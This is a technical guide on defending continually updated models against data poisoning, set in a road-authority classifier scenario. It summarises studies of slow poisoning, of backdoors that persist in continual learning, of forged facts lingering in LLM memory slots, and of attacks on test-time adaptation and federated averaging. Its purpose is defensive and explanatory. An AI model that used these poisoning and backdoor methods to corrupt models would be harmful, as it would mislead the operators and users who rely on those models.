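Korycki and Krawczyk use the term "adversarial drift" for a change that an attacker fakes, and divide it into two kinds. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker scatters single corrupted records through the data stream, which can slow down or exaggerate the model's response to a real change. In concept-based poisoning, the false records form a coherent pattern, as records from a new situation would, so a filter for isolated outliers doesn't catch them. They can trigger a false alarm or, if they arrive during a real change and contradict it, stop the model from adapting.

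Both kinds use up expert time. If false reports trigger alarms in ten districts at once, the authority has only 20 of its 200 inspector labels for each district. At a damage rate of 10%, 20 labels give a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so they can confirm only a very large change. The authority should therefore keep part of its weekly sample random, whatever alarms come in.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested five detectors, including two successors of DDM, on six artificial and six real data streams. In one test they gave between 5% and 25% of the records a wrong label at random. In the other they inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 records each. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, and they report that with enough of these patterns all five detectors ended up worse than random guessing. That is surprisingly severe, since 100 patterns make up only 2.5% of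 the shortest streams and 0.3% of the longest. The experiments don't show how much of the harm came from false alarms and how much from training on the false records.

Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent records and signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. It limits the influence of records with extreme losses and switches off inputs that a built-in noise model marks as corrupted. Accuracy fell much less with this detector under both kinds of attack. Its exact advantage is hard to judge from the summary scores, because their formula defines a loss, where lower should be better, but the comparison treats higher scores as better.

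The larger doubt is that the attacks used random wrong labels and ready-made patterns, which weren't designed to defeat this particular detector. Korycki and Krawczyk also expect false records to be a small part of the stream, which isn't true of the contractor that supplies 83% of the labels on its own patches. A detector that discounts small, coherent groups of unusual records might also discount the first correct photos of a new road surface.

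### Attacks that move slowly

To avoid alarms, an attacker can spread the change over many weeks. The best-known example involves a detector for floods of malicious traffic on Abilene, a research network in the United States. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the main patterns in how measurements vary together. It learned four such patterns from normal traffic and raised an alarm when too much of a new measurement did not fit them.

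Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, had an attacker send junk traffic along a route before flooding it, so that the detector would learn to treat large swings on that route as normal. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data, and 24% after a week in which junk raised the route's traffic by 10%. A slower attacker, who raised the volume by 5% each week, had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

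Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this slow method in more detail in *Antidote* (2009) and named it "Boiling Frog". The operator retrained the detector every week after removing any data it had flagged. This precaution has the same weakness as a filter that relies on the current model, because last week's slightly poisoned detector determines how much of this week's junk counts as normal.

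The road classifier's contradiction rate can fail to reveal such an attack. Suppose false labels raise the share of labels that contradict the model from 10% to 11%, and the authority trains on them. The model's predictions now match those false labels, so the attacker can shift the model further the next week while the contradiction rate stays at 11%. Week-to-week comparisons would show one small rise and then no change, even as the model's predictions kept shifting.

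Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a defence that measures spread with medians instead of the usual variance, because a few extreme values can greatly increase a variance but hardly affect a median. They report that poisoning did far less damage to this version, which worked about as well as the original when nobody attacked. A median stops helping once the attacker controls about half the values, so it would not protect the labels on the contractor's patches.

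Slow attacks don't always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested them on neural networks that learn the normal behaviour of industrial equipment and keep training while in use. The successful attacks moved in small steps from the normal signal to the one the attacker wanted the network to accept. But when the detector examined many short, overlapping stretches of an artificial signal, neither of two attack programs found a workable sequence for any significant attack at one of the tested positions. The overlap may have helped because each false reading had to look plausible in several stretches.

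### What a learner can't work out from the stream

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask which attacks a learner can withstand in the long run. They study regularisation-based learners, which pay a penalty for moving away from their previous parameters. Data arrives in T batches, called tasks, and after each one the learner chooses the parameters w that minimise

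average loss on the new task + ½(w − w_old)ᵀH(w − w_old)

The matrix H sets the penalty for moving the model in each direction. The larger H is, the less the model changes in response to new data. The defender chooses H, and the attacker, who knows the current model and data, chooses the poison.

Hu and Duan class attacks by three properties:

- Frequency: an attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, grows in proportion to T. It is infrequent if K stays below a fixed number however long the stream runs.
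- Size: M limits the average squared size of the changes in each poisoned task. An attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- Shift: a shifted attack changes the data in a consistent direction on average. A non-shifted attack adds noise that averages out to zero.

| Frequency | Size | Shifted? | What Hu and Duan prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee that the model approaches the truth |
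| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | The error shrinks to zero if the learner checks consecutive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | The error shrinks to zero, and a suitable penalty speeds this up |

#### Why frequent shifts defeat the learner

Their proof needs only a single number. Suppose the true share of damaged roads is w*, and each week's data gives w* plus random noise. The learner's new estimate is c times its old estimate plus (1 − c) times the week's figure, where c is between 0 and 1 and can vary from week to week. An attacker adds the same amount, Δ, to every week's figure. After T weeks, the average error is

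Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T) × (initial error − Δ)

If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the effect of the starting estimate disappears and the learner ends up wrong by Δ. Otherwise, part of any initial error remains forever, even when nobody attacks. No choice of penalty avoids both outcomes. With c = 0.9, a correct starting estimate and a false shift of 10 points, the estimate is 5 points off after seven weeks and 9 after 22.

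A true share of 10% with a false shift of 10 points produces exactly the same data as a true share of 20% with no attack, so no program can distinguish the two from that data alone, however it learns. This limit applies beyond regularisation, the subject of the theorem. The theorem shows that in some problems the learner has no guarantee, but not that every such attack succeeds.

Noise without a shift is less dangerous. If the learner averages T weeks, the attacker's contribution to the expected squared error is about M/T, which shrinks toward zero as T grows unless M grows as fast. Yes-or-no road labels can't take extreme values, so shifts are a much greater threat to the authority than noise.

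#### Checking two updates in a row

A large change to the model might come from an attack, or from clean data that corrects a model poisoned earlier. A learner that rejects every task causing such a change, to defend against infrequent attacks, could also reject the correction. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification combines the last two updates so that the model's state before them cancels out.

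In the single-number example with a constant c, the check works out as

latest update − c × previous update = (1 − c) × (this week's figure − last week's figure)

Suppose earlier poisoned data left the estimate at 15%, and two weeks of honest data both give 10%. With c = 0.9, the updates are −0.5 and −0.45 points, and the score is −0.45 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, so correcting the estimate raises no alarm. If this week's figure instead jumps from 10% to 20%, the score is 1 point, whatever the estimate was beforehand.

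The full method does the same for many parameters. It flags a score well above the recent average and discards the two latest updates, since it can't tell which of the two tasks was poisoned. Hu and Duan prove that, with a threshold derived from the noise, the final error is at most proportional to K²/(εT), where ε is the accepted chance of a false alarm anywhere in the stream. For five poisoned weeks, K²/T is 0.48 after one year and 0.05 after ten, so the guarantee is strong only when the stream is long and attacks are few. The threshold is also loose if nothing is known about the shape of the noise. For 100 tasks and ε = 0.05, it is about 45 times the typical score from noise alone. Well-behaved noise allows a tighter threshold.

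Hu and Duan divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each into 100 tasks of 500 images and poisoned ten of them. They trained a whole network on CIFAR-10, but only a final linear layer on CIFAR-100. The check found all ten attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the learner with the check stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. EWC, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data, and iCaRL, which rehearses stored examples, did not use the check and improved more slowly. There was little sign of the attacks in their accuracy on CIFAR-100, although the check's scores rose sharply.

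These attacks were easy to detect. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 features of every training image in a poisoned task, then stopped. If an attacker instead raised the false share of damaged roads by one point a week, consecutive weeks would differ by only one point, and the score would never build up.

The theorem also assumes a linear model, poisoned labels with untouched inputs, enough data about every feature and, most importantly, one correct set of parameters that never changes. The tasks in the experiments all came from a single shuffled dataset, so they didn't test whether the check can distinguish an attack from a real change. In the road example, a sudden frost would trigger it just as a sudden attack would. As written, the algorithm also drops its stored updates after an alarm, so it can't score the next task. A change that persists, real or false, would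 lose two updates and then enter the model.

#### Frequent noise without a shift

If an attacker adds noise to nearly every task, rejecting the poisoned ones would leave almost nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty H to protect the features the attacker can most easily exploit, which tend to be those with little honest data. With an earlier choice of penalty, the attacker's contribution to the error depends on the single weakest direction in the parameters. The new penalty spreads the effect over several directions, which lowers the error limit in the special case they analyse.

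On CIFAR-100, with every task open to attack, this defence improved faster and lost less accuracy than EWC or iCaRL. iCaRL had done better than EWC against occasional shifts, because its stored clean examples limited how much the model changed, but worse against constant noise. However, the defence would make the authority's model respond more slowly to photos of rare surfaces, including honest photos that show a real change.

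### Evidence from outside the stream

Because an attack can produce the same data as a real change, the authority needs evidence that the attacker can't alter. Fresh labels from the inspectors are the most direct kind. If the inspectors relabel a random sample of app photos, they can check the users' labels, but they can't tell whether the roads have changed, because a group could send genuine, correctly labelled photos of damage from the worst streets in the region. To find out whether the roads have changed, the inspectors have to visit randomly chosen stretches of road.

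A second source helps if the same people can't influence both. Ten app accounts that agree may belong to one haulage firm. Agreement between the app and the contractors is stronger evidence, unless a contractor's staff also use the app or both sources run the same faulty camera software. The authority can check its threat model for any single attacker who appears in the rows for both sources.

Physical measurements are harder to fake. Sensors in the authority's own vehicles can record jolts, and to imitate a rise in potholes, an attacker would have to tamper with the vehicles or damage the roads. But the sensors won't pick up hairline cracks, so they can confirm only some kinds of change. Weather records are weaker evidence, because although a hard frost makes a sudden rise in damage more believable, an attacker can wait for one.

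Waiting gives all this evidence time to arrive. It also defeats attackers who soon give up, and Korycki and Krawczyk expect real changes to become more visible over time while attacks come and go. But some attackers are patient, so waiting does little to show that a change is real unless new evidence arrives.

### One week or eighteen

Suppose the app asks users to photograph randomly chosen stretches of road and uses the labels to estimate the share that is damaged. In one week the estimate rises from 10% to 20%. The 500 accounts in the threat model supply 5% of the app's labels, so if the true share were still 10%, they could raise the estimate to at most 14.5%. So the roads have got worse, the app has a fault, or the group is more than twice as large as the authority thought.

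The inspectors visit 200 random stretches of the same road network. If the true share is still 10%, they should find about 20 damaged stretches, with a standard error of 4.2, or 2.1 percentage points. If it is 20%, they should find about 40, with a standard error of 5.7. A cut-off of 30 gives the wrong answer about 2% of the time if the share is still 10% and about 3% if it has risen to 20%, so one week of inspections is enough to tell whether the rise is real.

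Small changes take far longer to detect, because halving the size of a change quadruples the number of labels needed. The table shows how many labels it takes for the rise to equal two standard errors, assuming the authority knows the old share of 10% accurately.

| Rise in the share of damaged roads | Inspector labels | Time at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | Less than a week |
| 5 points | 144 | Less than a week |
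| 2 points | 900 | 4.5 weeks |
| 1 point | 3,600 | 18 weeks |
| 0.5 points | 14,400 | 72 weeks |

Even 18 weeks is an optimistic estimate. With 3,600 labels and a cut-off halfway between 10% and 11%, the authority would still reach the wrong conclusion about one time in six. Reducing the error rate to about one in forty would take 14,400 labels.

An attacker who adds one false point and then stops can therefore influence the model for months before the inspectors could prove it. An attacker who keeps adding to the error is easier to catch, provided the authority averages the gap between the app's estimate and the inspectors' from a fixed date. If the gap grows by one point a week, the average should exceed two standard errors in the fourth week, when the gap has reached 4 points. At a tenth of a point a week, this takes 19 weeks, by which time the gap is 1.9 points. If the authority compares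 each week only with the one before, it may never notice either attack. Checking the average every week makes a false alarm more likely, so in practice the threshold should be somewhat higher and the wait longer.

A one-point change can matter a great deal if it all comes from one group of photos. The 600 weekly photos of one firm's repair patches make up 1.1% of the total. If they all showed damage and the model learned to call every one of them sound, the overall share would fall by only about one point. A random sample of 200 would include about two such photos, so the inspectors need to sample such targets separately. The authority can't rely on detection alone for small, slow attacks. It also has to limit how far unverified labels can move the model while it waits.

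### Accept, hold or reject

For the 10-point rise, the authority can set a margin on either side of the cut-off and take a second week's sample if the result falls within that margin.

| App's estimate | Inspectors' random sample | Other evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 10% to 20% | 35 or more of 200 damaged | Sensors or repair crews also report more damage, or have no data | Accept: train on the new labels that pass screening, and renew the reference set |
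| Rises from 10% to 20% | 26 to 34 damaged | Any | Hold: keep the app's new labels out of training and sample another 200 stretches |
| Rises from 10% to 20% | 25 or fewer damaged | No physical sign of a change | Reject: leave out the new labels, then check the accounts and the app's software |
| Rises from 10% to 20% | Clear result | Reliable physical measurements contradict it | Hold: find out whether the inspectors and sensors cover the same roads |
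| Stays at 10% | 35 or more damaged | Any | Accept the inspectors' labels and hold the app's, since someone may be hiding the damage |
| Rises by 1 or 2 points | Too few labels to tell | None | Hold the unconfirmed part of the change and keep adding up the gap |
| Moves away slowly | Total gap exceeds the threshold | No innocent explanation | Reject the app's labels back to the last date when the two estimates agreed |

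Rejecting labels doesn't require proof that anyone lied. If a new version of the app blurs the photos, labels from that version are as unsuitable for training as deliberately false ones, even though the users have done nothing wrong.

During a hold, the model can still learn from the inspectors' labels. The authority should set an end date for each hold based on the number of labels it needs. For a suspected one-point rise, it might reasonably decide that the error is too small to justify 18 weeks of inspections, unless the change is concentrated on roads where a wrong answer is dangerous or someone could gain from it.

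## Choose how the model takes in new data

Some false records will pass the screening and inspections. The update method affects how much harm they do and whether the authority can undo it. Suppose one contracting firm uploads 50 photos of its own failed patches, all labelled "sound", and all 50 pass the checks.

### Plain gradient steps

The cheapest method applies the update rule to each new record and stores only the current parameters, so nothing protects the model against forgetting.

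The 50 false labels change parameters that the model also uses for every other photo. Later honest labels for the same kind of patch gradually outweigh the false ones, unless the firm, which supplies 83% of the labels for such patches, keeps lying. The authority can't remove the false labels' effect exactly by reversing their steps. In the two-parameter example, one false label moved the parameters from (0.5, −1.0) to (0.4, −1.05). If a true label for the same photo follows, they move to (0.512, −0.994). Reversing the false step then gives (0.612, −0.944), but without the false label the parameters would have been (0.6, −0.95). The error is small here, but it builds up over thousands of later steps because each depends on the altered parameters.

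Carnero, Martín and colleagues (2024), in *Online learning and continuous model upgrading with data streams*, extended Kafka-ML, an open-source system for training on data streams, to work continuously. The extended system replaces the model in use whenever a newer version scores better in validation. They state that it doesn't yet address catastrophic forgetting. If the validation records come from the same stream as the training records, false labels in that stream can also make a newer version score better.

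### Incremental trees and ensembles

A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the crack score is above 1.5, until a record reaches a leaf, where the most common label becomes the answer. An incremental tree keeps a count of labels at each leaf and turns the leaf into a new question when it has enough evidence. The usual version, the Hoeffding tree, does this when the best question beats the next best by more than

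ε = √(R² ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here n is the number of records at the leaf, R is the range of the quality score (1 for the usual score with two labels), and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong choice. With δ at one in ten million, the required lead is 0.20 after 200 records and 0.09 after 1,000. The formula assumes that records arrive at random, so δ doesn't limit an attacker's chance of success.

Suppose the leaf for the firm's patches has counted 40 "damaged" labels and 20 "sound" ones. The false batch adds 50 "sound" labels, bringing that count to 70 and changing the leaf's answer from "damaged" to "sound". If the authority has a log of the batch, it can subtract those 50 labels and restore the original answer. But if the batch made the tree add a new question, later records have already gone down the new branches, and the authority has to rebuild that part of the tree.

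Decision trees need little computing power. They also forget slowly, because a leaf that covers winter roads stays the same until winter photos reach it. They work poorly on raw pixels, so the authority would have to give them features from a fixed neural network.

An ensemble combines the answers of many trees. In a common method, each tree trains on each record a random number of times, and about 37% of the trees skip any given record. Skipping records this way gives little protection against 50 similar records, because nearly every tree will train on some of them.

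### Penalties that hold parameters in place

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Hu and Duan used for comparison, minimises

loss on the new data + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

where λ sets the overall strength of the penalty and Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of parameter i on the old data. A parameter with a large Fᵢ had a strong effect on the old answers, so moving it is expensive. This is Hu and Duan's penalty with a separate charge for each parameter. The method needs no old photos, only two extra numbers per parameter.

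The penalty preserves old values whether they came from honest or false labels. Suppose a parameter w has the value 1 and the loss on new data is ½w², so that new data alone would bring w to 0. If λF is 9, the best compromise is 0.9. The penalty has then preserved 90% of the old value, whether that value represents knowledge about winter roads or the effect of the false batch. If each weekly update applies the same penalty around the previous week's value, the false batch's effect takes seven weeks to fall below half.

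Calculating F only from verified records helps a little. The parameter for the yellow paint mark has a gradient of zero on every photo without the mark, so a clean reference set gives it an F of zero and the penalty doesn't protect it. If the calculation includes the poisoned photos, the parameter looks important.

In larger networks, *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) found that clean updates gradually erased backdoors planted only once, though those planted during the original training usually lasted longer. The persistent backdoors described earlier, which Guo and others introduced in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024), last longer because the attacker ties the trigger to parts of the network that stay stable during later training. A penalty against forgetting is likely to make those parts even more stable.

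### Replay, and who may write to the buffer

Replay usually prevents forgetting well, but it takes storage and extra training time. A false record in the buffer can also harm the model again every week.

How long this lasts depends on how the authority fills the buffer. If it keeps a random 5,000 of all the records that have ever arrived, the buffer should contain about 4.5 of the 50 false labels after the first week. After a year and 2.9 million records, the expected number is below 0.1. But a random buffer would also contain few photos of rare surfaces, so the authority might reserve 300 places for this type of patch to keep the model from forgetting it. Reserving places can also keep false labels in the buffer. If the authority fills the places at random from the week's 600 patch photos, about 25 false labels get in. If nothing replaces them and the model trains on the buffer once a week,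 it trains on each one 52 times in a year, or about 1,300 times in total.

The authority should therefore restrict who can write to the buffer:

- Inspectors' labels can go in immediately.
- Contractors' labels wait until the inspectors have checked a sample from that firm.
- App labels go in only after an inspector or an independent source has confirmed them.
- Labels produced by the model itself stay out.

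Each entry should include its source so that staff can delete everything from one firm. Deletion prevents further training on those records but doesn't undo the changes they have already made to the parameters.

### Adapters kept separate by trust level

An adapter is a small set of added parameters that the operator trains while the original network stays fixed. LoRA, a common method, trains two narrow tables whose product is added to a large table of parameters. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000, an adapter of width 8 has 16,000 parameters instead of a million. Training can't erase what the original network learned, because its parameters don't change, but a small adapter may also learn less from the new data.

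The authority could train the base model on inspectors' labels, freeze it, and train one adapter for each contracting firm and one for the app. The score s, which the classifier converts into a probability of damage, would then be

s = s_base + s_firms + s_app, with s_app limited to between −0.5 and 0.5

The app's adapter can lower a probability of 0.88 only to 0.82, however many false labels the app sends. It can reverse the answer only for photos to which the rest of the model gives a probability between 0.38 and 0.62.

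The 50 false labels would affect only that firm's adapter. The authority could switch it off the same day, but would also lose what the adapter had learned from the firm's correct labels. This works only if the authority trains each adapter with the others switched off. Otherwise, one adapter learns to compensate for another, and removing either changes the effect of the other.

### Purifying each batch before freezing a module

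A frozen module can also preserve a backdoor for good, because later training never changes it. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, tried to clean each batch before this happens. Their system has a frozen image network and adds a small module, called an expert, for each new task. It trains each expert in four steps:

1. It marks as suspicious any record whose label isn't among the task's permitted classes.
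2. It splits the images under each label into two groups by their features. Images that share a trigger tend to resemble one another, so it marks the more compact group as suspicious. It skips the split if the class has fewer than ten images, or if the groups are fairly balanced and the class isn't unusually large.
3. It trains the expert on the remaining images for five passes.
4. It gives the suspicious images new labels from whichever expert is most confident, keeps those whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as a typical image of the new class, and trains once more on everything it has kept.

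It then freezes the expert. When someone uses the model, the system selects the expert whose stored class averages are closest to the image.

The table shows results on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, which arrived in ten tasks. Of the training images, 5% had a visible trigger. Backdoor success is the share of test images with the trigger that the model put in the attacker's class.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
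|---|---|---|
| DER++ (replay) | 33.0 | 40.7 |
| ER-ACE (replay) | 58.8 | 0.8 |
| GEM (stored examples limit each step) | 75.3 | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuning as a defence | 74.4 | 33.9 |
| Purification, recovery and frozen experts | 90.9 | 0.07 |

The experts, rather than the purification, probably account for most of the large lead in accuracy. In a separate test with three repeats, the system reached 89.9% accuracy without any defence, but the backdoor worked 27.5% of the time. With the full defence, accuracy was 91.2% and the backdoor worked 0.08% of the time.

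The comparison with other methods is also weak because it uses one run per method, and the new system made six passes over the data while the others made one. The fine-tuning defence scored 39% on CIFAR-100 without an attack and 74% under attack, which suggests that its scores are unreliable.

It is unclear how much the recovery step contributes. Removing it made no difference beyond chance in the three-repeat test, but adding it raised accuracy from 62% to 91% in a single-run test. The gradient check compares gradient directions, which amounts to comparing features because each gradient is the record's features multiplied by one number, as in the road classifier.

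The filter would protect the road authority less well than it did in these experiments. In at least one of them, the attacker's class belonged to the first task, so in later tasks the first step alone could flag every poisoned image by its label. Road photos have only two labels, and both are always permitted, so that step couldn't flag a poisoned photo by its label. Correctly labelled photos of brick streets could also look suspicious because they might form a compact group. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't cover every attacker who designs images to avoid the filter.

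### Retraining from a stored log

With periodic retraining, the operator keeps every accepted record and regularly trains a new model from the same clean starting point. Nothing old is lost unless the operator removes it, but this method needs the most storage and computing. At 2 megabytes a photo, a year of the authority's data takes up about 5.7 terabytes. If the image network stays frozen, the authority can extract 512 features from each photo once, store them in about a kilobyte, and retrain only the last layer on about 3 gigabytes of features.

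Every new model learns from the 50 false labels until somebody notices them. The authority can then delete them and retrain, which removes their direct influence. Some indirect influence may remain in filter settings, trust scores or labels that an earlier model supplied, so the log should list the records used to produce each of these.

### New methods for large language models

Retraining a large language model from its whole log costs too much for most operators, so researchers are looking for ways to add knowledge without disturbing the rest. One approach uses memory layers, which contain a very large number of small memory slots but read only a few for each piece of text. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, updated only the slots with the highest value of

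(slot's share of the reads in this batch) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where B is the number of background batches of ordinary text and b is how many of them used the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that all of them used scores zero, so the method leaves it alone.

In one experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned 1,000 facts in sequence, updating 500 of its million memory slots at a time. Its score on unrelated questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for training all parameters. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already trained models and also reported little forgetting.

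A forged fact would probably persist in such a model, because the formula selects slots that ordinary text rarely uses, and later clean training is least likely to overwrite those slots. But the operator could save the old contents of the 500 slots before each update and restore them if no later update has used those slots. The experiments on forgetting didn't test either possibility, because they used data that nobody had tampered with.

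Self-distillation changes the training examples instead. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model, a teacher that receives a question with an expert's answer and a student that receives only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training brings its probabilities for each next word closer to the teacher's. The teacher differs less from the original model than a model trained directly on the expert answers would, so the student has less to unlearn.

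On questions about events after the model's training data ended, the student answered 89% fully correctly, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that drew on the same events indirectly, it scored 98% against 80%. It also learned three skills in a row while keeping the earlier ones. Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left noisy demonstrations and users' conversations to future work. The method doesn't check whether the expert's answer is true, so a forged answer would probably pass from teacher to student as easily as a true one.

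The protection against forgetting is also less dependable than these results suggest. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, using a related method whose teacher sees feedback. The model's mathematics score rose to 56% but fell to 34% by the end, and its tool-use score fell to 10%. When the teacher also moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model collapsed after the third subject, because quirks were amplified as they passed back and forth between teacher and student. A model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores whole answers, learned more slowly but finished above its starting level in every category. These tests used no hostile data either, but the same loop might also amplify quirks introduced by poisoned data.

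*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes storing new information in fast, temporary memory and moving it into slower parameters at intervals. The interval could be a good time for an operator with untrusted sources to check the new information before it becomes permanent.

### Models that adapt without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to unlabelled inputs while people are using it. For example, if fog makes every photo paler, the model can correct for this before anyone has labelled any foggy photos. Many methods do this by normalising each feature with the average of the current batch. Some also change parameters to make the model's predictions more confident.

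The batch average lets one user's photo affect another's answer. Suppose the server handles 20 photos at a time, subtracts the batch's average crack score from each photo's score, and reports damage if the result is positive. A photo of a cracked road with a score of 2 in a batch averaging 1 gets +1, so the model reports damage. If an attacker submits one photo with a score of 41 and the other 19 average 1, the batch average rises to 3 and the cracked road gets −1, so the model misses the damage. Real attacks use small pixel changes rather than obvious outliers. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) found that when hostile images made up 5% of a batch, they could force errors of the attacker's choosing on other images more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a set of distorted photographs.

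Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, objected to the assumption that this attacker could see other users' inputs and the model's current state. They gave the attacker only the original model and the answers to its own submissions. The table shows percentage error rates for evenly spread attacks on CIFAR-10-C, a dataset of small, distorted photographs.

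| Method | No attack | Worst of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| TENT | 19.7 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 45.2 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 |

Under attack, TENT did far worse than a model that never adapted, but CoTTA and ROID still did far better. On larger photographs, concentrated attacks raised CoTTA's error from 63% to 72%, compared with 82% without adaptation. Su and colleagues found that it helps to ignore inputs the model is unsure about, compare altered copies of an input, average parameters over time, and reset randomly chosen parameters to their original values.

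Those attacks aimed to cause errors of any kind, which an operator might notice. The attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) instead redirected the model's answers only for images with a chosen mark, including other users' images. It worked about 90% of the time, while the overall mix of answers stayed close to normal. The attacker knew the original model but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images, and needed its own images to be in the same batch as the victim's. A road authority that watches only the daily share of "damaged" answers would miss such an attack.

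*MedBN* (2024) defends against hostile inputs by using medians instead of batch averages. In the 20-photo example, the median would barely move. A simpler precaution is to adapt separately for each camera, so that no batch mixes strangers' photos, and to reset to the released model every day. These steps limit the damage to one device but don't prevent it. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) warns that hostile inputs can also corrupt federated devices that each adapt locally.

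### Devices that are often offline

A contractor's vehicle may have little computing power and no connection for weeks. If the 5,000 weekly labels come from 100 vehicles, each takes about 50 photos a week. Three weeks of photos take up 300 megabytes, so the vehicle can keep them all, along with the time, place, label, signature and model version. A smaller device could keep just the features the image network extracts, at a kilobyte per photo, but then the authority couldn't inspect the original image, and the features would be useless once the authority changed that network. If storage runs out, deleting records at random is safer than letting the driver choose.

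The vehicle should keep the changes it makes by itself to a minimum. Correcting for its camera's brightness is reasonable, and retraining a last layer with 513 parameters takes little energy, especially while the vehicle charges at the depot. Those changes should stay in a separate local layer that the authority can erase without changing the released model. Merging them with other vehicles' changes is a separate decision.

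Old data can still be good training data. A three-week-old photo of a pothole correctly labelled "damaged" is still a good example of damage, even if a crew has since filled the hole. The label would be wrong only on a map of current road conditions. The authority should relabel or drop old photos if its definition of damage has changed, and sort the rest by date taken.

The vehicle's local training can also become outdated when the authority releases new versions of the model. If the vehicle started from version 10 and the authority has since released version 13, the changes may not fit the new parameters, so the vehicle should download version 13 and repeat the training on its stored photos. When 15,000 labels arrive in one evening, training on them in one run could cause a lot of forgetting, so the authority should mix them with older and more recent records instead.

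### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Suitable method | What to do about a bad batch |
|---|---|---|
| Records can't be stored and mistakes are cheap | Plain gradient steps | Return to a model saved before it |
| Few numerical inputs and little computing power | Incremental trees | Subtract its counts and rebuild affected branches |
| Old data must be deleted, but sources are reliable | Penalty, with importance measured on verified data | Return to an earlier model, since the effect fades slowly |
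| Old conditions return, but storage is limited | Replay from a restricted buffer | Delete its records and retrain from an earlier model |
| Sources deserve different levels of trust | Separate adapters with limited effect | Switch off or retrain one adapter |
| The operator can store everything and wait for each update | Retraining from a log | Delete its records and retrain |
| Conditions change before labels arrive | Adaptation on each device, with regular resets | Reset the device |

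The road authority can store everything and needs only one update a week, so retraining from a log suits it best. It should freeze the image network, retrain the last layer on labels from inspectors and contractors, and give the app a separate adapter with a limited effect. Vehicles can correct for their own cameras, but the app's server shouldn't adapt to batches of strangers' photos. If an inspector discovers the 50 false labels ten weeks later, the authority can delete them, retrain the last layer overnight, and recalculate the firm's trust score and any filter settings based on its photos.

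## Combine updates from devices that report irregularly

The road authority can retrain from a log only if it has the photos. A contractor might refuse to hand them over, for example because they show customers' premises. Federated learning avoids this problem by leaving the photos on the vehicles. But then the authority can't check the photos behind a suspicious update, so it has to judge the update itself.

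One round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the vehicles at the depot.
2. Each vehicle trains the model on its own photos and sends back the change in each parameter.
3. The server combines these changes into one and adds it to the model.

If the vehicles train only the last layer, an update has 513 numbers and takes up about 2 kilobytes, while 50 photos take up 100 megabytes. FedAvg, the usual way to combine updates, averages them, weighting each vehicle's update by its number of photos.

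### How one vehicle can control the average

Suppose five vehicles with equal weights each propose a change to one parameter. Four are honest and send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.03. The fifth sends −9.1 to bring the sum of all five to −5 and their average to −1.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one attacker can move any fixed weighted average to a target of its choice, with any number of parameters and participants. To hit the target exactly, the attacker needs to know the other updates, but it can ruin the model without them by sending a huge number. Under FedAvg, it could also claim to have more photos than it does to increase its weight in the average. "Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may send anything, after a puzzle about treacherous generals.

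### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation combines updates so that a minority of bad ones has limited effect. Three rules are standard:

- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately, sorts the values that the vehicles sent for it, and uses the middle one.
- The trimmed mean also takes each parameter separately. It drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. For protection, k must be at least the number of dishonest vehicles.
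- Krum compares whole updates. With n updates, of which at most f are dishonest, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses the update with the lowest total.

| Rule | Calculation on −9.1, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −5 divided by 5 | −1.00 |
| Median | Middle value | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | Average of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.93 |
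| Krum, f = 1 | Totals of 198.05, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.13 | 1.10 |

Whatever the fifth vehicle sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1, and the trimmed mean between 0.93 and 1.13.

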